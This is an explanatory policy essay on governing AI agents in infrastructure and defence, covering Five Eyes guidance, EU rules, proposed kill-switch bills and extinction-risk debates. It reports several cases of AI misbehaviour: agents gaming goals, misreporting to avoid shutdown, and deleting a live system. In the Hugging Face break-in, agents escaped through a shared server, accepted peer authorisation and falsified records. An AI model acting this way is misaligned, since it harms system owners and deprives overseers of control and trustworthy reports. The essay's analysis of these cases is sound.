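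A direct line between the two armed forces might do more to prevent a flash war than another statement of principle. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two leaders agreed to this in September. In the example above, an officer in country A could have used such a channel to report that a drone had malfunctioned, but the call would have needed to arrive before country B's software detected the launchers.

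## The Five Eyes guidance on AI agents in infrastructure and defence

Governments' promises about nuclear weapons are a sentence or two long, while their guidance on the AI agents that organisations are installing on ordinary computer networks is far longer. On May 1, 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five partners from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance: the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cybersecurity centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

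The agencies assume that AI agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors". They give no examples or figures, so they could mean agents that control pumps or agents that answer a water company's email. The second is more likely for now. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), CISA and eight partners wrote that language models typically work in a company's business network, while simpler predictive models work closer to the machinery.

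The agencies write that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities", but recommend using them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". If agents do already support such capabilities, some organisations had gone beyond the advice before it was published. One of them may be the US Defense Department, the NSA's parent, whose January strategy included AI support for "kill chain execution".

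### Five groups of risk

ASD's ACSC and its partners sort the dangers into five groups and illustrate them with invented cases.

| Risk | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent can use the company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on, and approves payments through it | Give each agent only the access its task needs |
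| Design and configuration | A customer support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker inside its scheduling software can keep reaching customers' accounts | Check permission again at every request |
| Behaviour | An agent with orders to keep a system running disables security updates, because they require restarts | Test for such shortcuts and list what the agent must not do |
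| Structure | Agents hand an unclear task back and forth until the system slows down. One invents an answer and the others accept it | Isolate agents from one another and cap the resources they use |
| Accountability | Several agents jointly approve a wrong payment, and scattered logs do not show which of them made the mistake | Keep one set of logs and make a named person responsible |

Most of these would be familiar to a security engineer. The purchasing agent is a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone without authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The attack is hard to spot because the logs show a trusted agent making payments, as it is supposed to.

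The uptime agent is different because nobody attacks it. It achieves its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, and may misreport their actions to avoid a shutdown. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat deception and self-preserving behaviour as indicators of an approaching loss of control. The agencies list them in the same document as stolen passwords and propose the same sort of remedy: adversarial tests, alarms that trigger when an agent's actions do not match its stated intentions, and a way to return to an earlier version. The agencies describe AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" that belong in existing security frameworks.

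This approach is practical because a utility's security team already knows how to restrict an account, and can do so without deciding whether an agent has aims of its own. The break-in at Hugging Face two months later suggests that much of the advice was sound. The agencies had recommended human approval before an agent opens an outside connection, cryptographic signatures on commands, and logs that agents cannot write to. In the break-in, OpenAI's agents got out through a shared server, accepted "GO" from another agent as authorisation, and falsified records.

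The advice to let agents check other agents looks weaker. The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person only when the stakes are high. If two reviewers each miss 5% of bad actions and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.25%. If they are copies of one model, like most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, they may both miss the same 5%. The agencies warn that interactions between agents can become unstable, but they use "rogue agents" to mean agents that an attacker has compromised, not agents that go wrong together without an attacker.

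### The main instructions

Before installing an agent, an organisation should consider whether it needs one. The agencies note that dropping a pointless task can be safer than automating it. If the organisation goes ahead, it should begin with low-risk work, widen the agent's access in stages and narrow it again after a failure. It should issue credentials for powerful actions only when they are needed and have them expire soon afterwards.

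A person should approve any action where a mistake could do serious harm, such as "system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records". The organisation has to decide which actions these are, because an agent could classify a deletion as routine. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Under the guidance, it would have needed a person's approval before deleting the logs.

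Until standards and tests improve, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. At a water company, an agent could draft a maintenance schedule, because an engineer can correct it, but it should not open a valve, because nobody can recover the water it releases. Many actions are only partly reversible. A company can restore a deleted server from a copy, but its customers have to do without the server in the meantime.

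### Kiro deletes an environment

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the software ran, and the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter gave this account to the Financial Times, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro reportedly had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to review its changes.

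Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the interruption brief without giving its length, and did not address what Kiro decided to do. The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving a tool called Amazon Q Developer, but Amazon says this claim is "entirely false". An employee quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

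Amazon also called it a coincidence that AI was involved, arguing that a person with the same access could have made the same mistake. Gizmodo's *Amazon reportedly pins the blame for AI caused outage on humans* counters that no person did. Both points are fair. The outage required both a drastic choice by the agent and a role that allowed it, which the Five Eyes agencies would class as problems of behaviour and privilege respectively. The agent's choice still matters, but Amazon was right to start with access, because correcting a role is much easier than making sure that an agent never chooses badly.

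Least privilege would have prevented the outage if Kiro's role had not included permission to delete a live environment. However, Amazon says the role was misconfigured, so the company probably intended narrower access and failed to set it up. The instruction to require human approval for resets and deletions is more dependable in this case, provided that separate software enforces it so the agent cannot skip it. A colleague who saw a proposal to delete a system in use would probably have asked why. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

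The more changes people have to review, the more the work slows down. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes a day and each review takes five minutes. Reviewing everything would take almost 17 hours of staff time a day, which could cancel the benefit of having the agent. If only four of the changes delete or reset something, reviewing just those would take 20 minutes. Waiting for a reviewer may cause more delay than the review itself, because an agent that proposes a reset at three in the morning has to stop until somebody answers. That delay does the most harm during an outage, when a reset may be the quickest repair.

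In March 2026, after a series of outages, Amazon's retail business decided that senior engineers must approve changes made with AI, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Changes will wait longer because senior engineers are scarcer than peer reviewers. An internal briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in the outages and described safeguards for new uses as "not yet fully established". Fortune (2026) reports that someone later deleted the note's reference to AI's role. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI.

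### Stricter advice for machinery

In December 2025, CISA and partners including the German and Dutch cybersecurity agencies published stricter principles for operational technology, where damage is harder to undo. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. The principles advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. Operators should also be able to return every AI-assisted process to manual operation or conventional automation, and should decide in advance how poorly the AI can perform before they do so.

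Staff need to keep the skills for that return. The agencies suggest training them to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. They also advise operators to require suppliers to disclose any AI built into their equipment and to let the operator turn it off. Some devices now come with built-in AI and need an internet connection to work, so a utility could acquire both without intending to.

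The most useful recommendation is that equipment should send its readings out to the AI system, and the AI system should have no standing connection back in. For example, a pump could report its vibration to a model on the business network. If the model predicts that a bearing will soon fail, an engineer schedules the repair. Even if the model is wrong, is controlled by an attacker, or pursues an aim nobody intended, it can't start the pump. Unlike much of the May guidance, this protection doesn't depend on detecting bad behaviour.

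However, a one-way connection only works for AI systems that give advice, because a system that coordinates batteries or disconnects customers has to send commands. For such systems, CISA and its partners recommend caution, safety thresholds and points at which a person can intervene, but they concede that a problem can escalate before operators notice it. When a power grid problem leaves less than two seconds to respond, only their advice to return to conventional automation still works.

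The December principles deal mainly with inaccurate models, false alarms, cyberattacks and lost skills, and barely cover agents that deceive or game their instructions. The May guidance covers such agents but concentrates on office and cloud systems. A utility would need the May guidance for the agents in its offices and the December principles for the boundary between those offices and the plant.

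### What the EU has made compulsory

CISA and its partners state that every action in the December principles is voluntary, and the May guidance also contains only recommendations. The EU's AI Act, however, creates legal duties for some of the same systems. Its *Annex III* classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records, and design the systems so that people can oversee and interrupt them. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

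These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but less than a month before that date the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to December 2, 2027. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and legislators judged that keeping the original date would raise companies' costs too much. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now August 2, 2028.

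Even then, a system already on the market before December 2, 2027 will be exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, and so will later units of the same type and model. A supplier that sold its first grid controller in November 2027 could keep selling identical ones for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption may matter less for AI that needs frequent updates, but regulators or courts will have to decide when retraining a model counts as a significant change.

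The definition of a safety component narrows the law further. Under the amended text, it is a component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Legislators explained that AI used solely for efficiency, convenience or better performance has no safety function. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a set of draft examples, shows where the line might fall:

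| Counts as high-risk | Does not count |
|---|---|
| An AI pressure sensor in a drinking water system | A tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
| A system that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | A system that analyses traffic flow but changes nothing |
| A fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre | A tool that predicts the load on a data network |
| A monitor that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | A forecast of imbalances on the grid |

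The Commission accepts that a malfunction in the last forecasting tool could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but excludes the tool because the link to harm is indirect. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was using AI mostly for forecasts. The Commission's examples are also hard to reconcile. It includes a monitor that detects anomalies in grid data to support critical decisions, but excludes a similar one whose findings an operator checks.

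An AI system that switches half a million air conditioners to save money is harder to classify. Efficiency is not a safety function, but the definition also covers systems whose failure could endanger people, and this system's failure could. Kiro is a general coding agent, so it would almost certainly not count as a safety component. The European Commission's draft guidelines will not settle such questions. The Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

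### The exemption for defence

None of these duties apply to AI that armed forces or their suppliers use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act justifies this partly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and partly because international law governs military action. International law regulates how armies treat civilians, but it doesn't require a supplier to keep logs or include a way to interrupt a model.

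The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If an army and a power company use the same model, the law can apply to the power company's use without affecting the army's. Some cases are less clear, such as when a government agency uses AI to protect a civilian grid from sabotage. An article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, argues that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice, and that a future court ruling could narrow the exemption.

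The Five Eyes agencies address both infrastructure and defence, while the EU's duties cover part of infrastructure and leave defence to national governments. Armed forces can set binding rules for themselves, as the Pentagon does with its directive on autonomous weapons, but they can also rewrite or waive those rules.

### Whether anyone follows the advice

The available evidence on compliance is weak. The security company e2e-assure warned in Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* that controls on operational technology lag behind official advice. The company may be right, but it has a commercial interest in the warning. New York's order that utilities list their uses of AI should produce better evidence if the lists show what each system is allowed to do.

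Individual cases show how easily even experts depart from the advice. Two months after the May guidance, OpenAI was running agents that shared a server with a route to the internet. Britain's cybersecurity centre helped write the guidance, but the British government's AI Security Institute gave hacking agents an open internet connection without instructing them to leave outsiders alone. Both organisations were testing dangerous capabilities, which gave them reasons a water company would not have to loosen restrictions. They also had more expertise than almost any water company. The May guidance contains more than a hundred recommended practices but gives little indication of which ones a small utility should adopt first.

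Critics of voluntary rules expect competition to weaken those rules, as Stix and colleagues predict for limits on permissions. Amazon's case offers some support for this view. Gizmodo reports that the company pushed its engineers to use Kiro instead of competitors' tools, and Amazon made review mandatory only after the outage.

But Amazon added the review even though no law required it. A company that bears the losses from its own outages has an incentive to prevent them. That incentive is weaker for a utility, because its customers bear most of the losses from a blackout. Regulators could strengthen it by making a few of the recommendations licence conditions, starting with human approval for irreversible actions and a tested way to run the plant without AI.

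Binding rules can also be delayed under pressure. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, then postponed the infrastructure duties by 16 months, partly because of the cost to companies. Operators could use the December 2025 principles as soon as they were published, two years before the EU's duties are due to begin.

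## Laws to force the shutdown of an AI system

Lawmakers in Washington and London have proposed letting the government order an AI system shut down after it fails, whereas the Five Eyes guidance and the EU's duties cover what operators should do beforehand. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. Congress on July 23. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face.

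### What the US bill requires

The bill covers only very large AI businesses. Developing the AI system must have used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. At $2.50 an hour per chip, that is 40 million chip-hours, or about 18,000 AI chips running for three months. The company must also offer the system to others, for example as an online service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Because the first threshold is in dollars, a system could fall below it as chips get cheaper, though the secretary of homeland security would have to update the definitions every year.

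A covered company would need the technical ability to stop a model's output, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The secretary, acting through the director of CISA, would set the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law and would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model or disabling one capability.

The secretary could order a company to take any of these actions after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, and the secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would count:

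- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

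Only the trigger for deaths and damage requires harm, so the government could act early under the others. But the definition of a loss-of-control scenario is almost as loose as the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. If a waterworks told an agent to compare pump prices and the agent bought a pump, the purchase might qualify.

Nothing that happens during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or "other structured testing" counts as a covered incident.

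A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. If it received an order, it would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify this. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours or go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the request to the secretary would not suspend the order.

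Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earned $40 billion a year from its models would take in about $110 million a day, so paying the fines might be cheaper than shutting down. However, the secretary could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court.

In late November, Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January, or its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. He will have more influence by then, since House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post. A rival bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers transparency, audits and incident reports, and as introduced would stop states from adding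 new duties in those areas.

### Three events under the bill

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill's wording probably would not cover it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that a test is no longer in a controlled environment once agents run commands on another company's servers, and that some of the agents ran on a public product, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a good defence.

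Even if the bill had applied, a shutdown order would have come too late, because Hugging Face had locked out the last agents a week before OpenAI knew they were its own. The duty to maintain a working off switch might have helped more, because OpenAI needed ten days to find every job it had to stop. Congress could extend the bill to cover unreleased models and any incident that affects outsiders' systems, even if it starts in a test.

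The false report on the Chinese ship would not have been a covered incident either. The chatbot gave a wrong answer, but it had no apparent goal of its own, hid nothing from a monitor and caused no deaths. If the boarding had led to a fight that killed ten people, lawyers could have argued over whether the chatbot or the officers caused the deaths. Shutting down the chatbot would not have helped, because the report was already circulating and the aircraft were in the air, so somebody had to call off the military operation.

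Whether the bill would cover an AI system in a utility's control room depends on the kind of system. A program that forecasts demand costs far less than $100 million to develop, so the bill would not apply however badly it failed. If the utility used an agent built on a frontier model, the bill would cover the model's developer but not the utility. If the agent disconnected customers against instructions, that could meet the definition of a loss-of-control scenario. If it disconnected them because it misplaced a decimal, the definition would not be met, because the error involves no unintended goal, and the government could act only after ten deaths or $100 million in damage. If each megawatt-hour of lost electricity costs customers $10,000, a 1 GW blackout would cause $100 million in damage after ten hours, and the utility's own operators should have switched the agent off long before then.

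### Copies that an order might not reach

A shutdown order would go to a company, which can stop only the copies it controls. A federal court found in August that Anthropic cannot access the military's version of Claude, so Anthropic could not carry out an order to stop it. The Pentagon could stop it, but the bill gives the secretary of homeland security no authority over the Pentagon, and the president would have to settle any disagreement. The bill contains no military exemption, so it might require Anthropic to build a remote off switch into Claude's classified version. The Pentagon would have good reason to refuse, since an enemy who found the switch could use it during a battle.

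Models with public weights are even harder to stop, because their developers cannot recall the copies that other people run. A large US cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting such a model might be covered by the bill, but a criminal group running a copy on rented or stolen machines would not be, and would ignore an order anyway. The bill instructs the secretary to consider how developers release their weights when updating the definitions, but an update would not remove copies already in circulation.

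In August Lieu argued that Congress had to act this year because advanced "closed-weight" models were already hacking other companies, according to CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Even if the bill became law in December, the first rules would not be due until March 2027. An open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra could appear at about the same time, based on AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

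### Britain's proposals

British MPs proposed a shutdown power before the Hugging Face break-in. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked with the campaign group ControlAI on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and 11 other MPs from several parties supported it. The amendment would allow regulations to give a minister the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency (UK Parliament, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026).

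The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this posed a "catastrophic risk", such as large-scale disruption to infrastructure. The AI would not have to be acting autonomously, so unlike the US bill, the amendment clearly covers a criminal who uses a model that follows instructions. The amendment would also require data centres to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep secure communication channels open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Before restarting after a shutdown, a data centre would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another.

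Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the record of the House of Commons debate of June 16, includes the text of Sobel's proposal. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), MPs voted on three other proposals that day but not on Sobel's. They then passed the bill.

Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron revived the idea in the House of Lords. Their version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), added duties for AI providers as well as data centres, with up to two years in prison for failing to meet them. Kidron also proposed that some AI products should need AISI's approval before release. This would require proof that they could not evade shutdown or greatly speed up sophisticated attacks on infrastructure, so the models that solved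 Zero Energy would be unlikely to gain approval.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled its own AI amendment on October 19. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the legislation as still "progressing through Parliament".

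Britain depends mainly on American and Chinese models, as Smith notes, which limits what a British shutdown order could do. A minister could close a data centre near London, but an agent attacking a British water company might be running in Virginia. Closing a data centre would also stop everything else running there, perhaps including a hospital's records system.

### Who has to be convinced, and when

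Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in the US Congress that sets a stricter test for government action. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

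| Proposal | Who decides | What they must establish | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary of homeland security | A covered incident has already occurred | The company can appeal afterwards |
| British amendment | A minister, once regulations grant the power | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk | A report to Parliament within seven days |
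| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | The model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The judge rules before anything happens |

A judge can protect a company from a mistaken or vindictive official, but the government would need time to gather evidence. Clear evidence of a catastrophic risk may not appear until the catastrophe has begun. Under Lieu's bill the government could act sooner after a minor incident, but it could not act on a forecast before any incident had happened.

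Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement on human control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The compact would not itself shut down a model in another country, but a promise to disclose incidents could help a country find out whose agent was attacking it.

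### The time before the order

A year before the break-in, the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) warned that nobody had set clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It divides preparation into detection, escalation and containment.

To detect loss of control, Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of it and the signs to look for, improve their tests, and track large computing resources. For escalation, they propose that developers write and practise procedures for getting warnings to someone who can act on them, and that governments consider mandatory incident reports and protect employees who raise concerns. They want fast and flexible containment measures prepared in advance, because these may fail if an AI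 system already controls substantial resources.

The events at OpenAI support the emphasis on escalation, because what staff knew about the message board in June did not reach the leaders in charge. A legal duty to report incidents to the government would not have helped unless that information had first reached those leaders.

OpenAI has since made the last step much faster. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. On July 19, however, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the start of the shutdown, so a faster switch would have made little difference without a faster decision. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for dismissing a severe alert would have saved about five hours.

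The reporting deadline in Lieu's bill is far longer. A company could wait 15 days before telling the government about an incident, and officials would then have to consult one another. Another British proposal in the June debate would have given the national cyber incident team 72 hours to pass technical details of AI-related incidents to AISI. Neither deadline is short enough to help during an attack, so the company or the operator would usually have to stop the system before the government knew about the attack.

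### When stopping does harm

Shutting down an AI system can be dangerous if people depend on it. Suppose an AI model controls the pumps that fill a town's water tower. If the tower holds 2 million litres and the town uses 250,000 litres an hour, staff have eight hours to reach the pumping station and run it by hand. If a power grid's batteries depend on one model, operators might have less than a second, so the fallback must already be running.

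The fallback also has to be independent of whatever failed. The US bill mentions moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, but the earlier version may have the same flaw, and that version would be useless if the whole data centre were off. A backup also needs enough capacity. If 50 utilities lost the same model and switched to the same substitute, it could fail under the load. The people or software taking over would need to know which valves were open and which commands were still waiting to be carried out, or they could make things worse by repeating a command.

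The US bill would require the secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules. But it would not require a utility to have a fallback, and a company that received a shutdown order would only have to warn its customers "to the extent practicable". The British amendment would require data centres to practise shutdowns, but their customers would not have to practise operating without the data centres.

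Waymo showed in November 2026 how a shutdown can work when an alternative exists. On November 11, California barred the company's driverless taxis from freeways after several had entered a construction closure, including one that had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the taxis were still running on city streets a week later, where they provide more than half a million rides a week. Passengers could accept a slower route, drive themselves or take a train.

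The pause stopped one use of the system in the setting where it had failed, and left the rest running. California did not need a kill switch law because driverless cars operate there under state permits. Water and electricity regulators could attach similar conditions to the licences they issue and order a utility to stop using an AI system for one task. Such orders would cover the cheap forecasting program that Lieu's bill misses, as well as open-weight models running on the utility's own computers.

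Stopping is not always safe, even for a car. When a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic.

### Brakes and power grabs

Supporters argue that AI companies should not be free to decide whether their most powerful products have an off switch. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says in Lieu's announcement that no law guarantees that developers can shut their models down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network expects the requirement to help the industry, since "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Customers may trust a product more if they know someone can stop it, but a utility would also want to know that nobody would stop it without warning. The announcement also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that the idea is popular,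 but weak evidence of what voters think of the triggers or the appeals process.

Opponents fear that governments would abuse the power. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) warns in its headline that the US government could shut down AI "on a whim". That is overstated, since the secretary would need a covered incident, but the loss-of-control trigger is broad enough that a hostile official might find one. The government's recent blacklisting of Anthropic, on which the courts have split, is a reason for suspicion.

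The supporters' best reply is that the government can already block models by less suitable means. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily cut off access to new Anthropic models (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Lieu's bill would at least add a defined trigger, a report to Congress and a route of appeal. But it would not repeal the export law, so an official who disliked those conditions could still use export controls instead.

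Other countries have noticed that Washington can cut off their access to US technology. A British hospital that used an American model, for example, could lose it if an incident in Texas led to a shutdown. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology. In Britain, ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports the view that companies also need to rely less on foreign technology.

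Hackers could also target an off switch. In the Commons debate, the chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy said that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. A hacker who took over the channel for shutdown orders could cause the outage that the law was meant to prevent. Companies could reduce this risk by requiring two officials to sign each order cryptographically and a person to confirm it through a separate channel, which would delay the shutdown by a few minutes.

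Congress could also limit political abuse without delaying the response, for example by letting an emergency order take effect at once but expire after seven days unless a judge extended it. Anthropic's draft would have the judge rule before the shutdown, when there is the least time and evidence. Lieu's bill would let an order stand indefinitely unless the company won an appeal. With an expiry date, the government would have to prove its case after the immediate danger had passed.

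## Is the warning accurate, and does it distract?

How much power governments should have to switch off AI systems depends on how dangerous those systems are, which experts sharply dispute. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts brought the dispute to a much larger audience. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that they reached more than 100 million people overnight.

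Coxon added that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a colleague at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI at over 10%. Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time important current staff endorsed the view (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that without more work on safeguards, large numbers of agents acting together could seize the internet within six to twelve months (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026).

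Amodei's warning is the only one of the three that anyone can check soon, because its window runs from March to September 2027. If nothing happens in that period, Amodei could still credit the safeguards.

### Four premises

Academic researchers had made a similar case for years. The best known are Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. In October 2025 all three signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues argue that the danger comes from agents, because a system that plans towards a goal has a reason to resist anyone who would stop it. They propose building AI that explains and predicts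 but does not act. Russell has long warned that a machine will sacrifice whatever its instructions leave out. Hinton compares AI to a charming tiger cub that will grow up to be dangerous.

Their case for near-term danger rests on four premises: capabilities are rising fast, training does not reliably produce the aims developers intend, competition pushes AI into high-stakes uses, and recovery gets harder as people come to depend on AI.

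The evidence is strongest on capabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, and that the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, going from half an hour to 12 hours would take 4.6 doublings, or about 32 months. But within months, AISI found models succeeding at hacking tasks that take experts up to 12 hours. The two tests measure different skills, so the results don't show that progress sped up in every skill, but hacking is the one that matters most for infrastructure.

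The premise about training also has good support. Developers often train a model by rewarding answers that people rate highly, so it can earn the reward with an answer that only seems right. In one experiment that Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe, such feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at answering correctly. Early evidence suggests that more capable models find more of these shortcuts. In July, OpenAI's agents similarly tried to fool a scorer instead of doing the task.

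But those agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain power. Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, uses the break-in to argue that a superintelligent AI would have "its own aspirations and preferences" and no loyalty to its makers. The investigators found nothing like this, but their findings are still worrying because hundreds of agents with a petty aim were enough to compromise two companies' servers.

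Competition among the AI companies is easy to see. According to a photo caption in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" of Claude is further evidence. The premise of competition is weaker for power companies. Grid operators face reliability rules and have little to gain from being first, and the AI tools that ERCOT described in 2025 only made forecasts.

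The premise about recovery has the least direct evidence. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises in which participants responded to an imagined loss of control at a leading AI company. The institute concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. Such exercises can expose a missing procedure, but they can't show how a utility would cope after ten years of relying on AI, because no utility has relied on it that long.

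If all four premises are true, more agents will exceed their limits, their owners will sometimes notice late, and some of the damage will be hard to undo. That is enough to predict a bounded loss of control at some point. Extinction requires much more, including systems that could hold out against governments determined to stop them, and nothing that happened in 2026 came close to testing whether any system could do so.

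### What the estimates measure

Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years, and in a television interview the following April he gave the same range for an AI takeover. If the risk of extinction were the same every year, his 30-year estimate would imply a risk of about 1% to 2% over the next three years. Hinton presumably expects the risk to rise as AI improves, so his figure for the next three years would be lower.

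In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate for the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%. That figure does not measure the chance that AI will black out a region or start a skirmish by 2029, for which there is no good published estimate.

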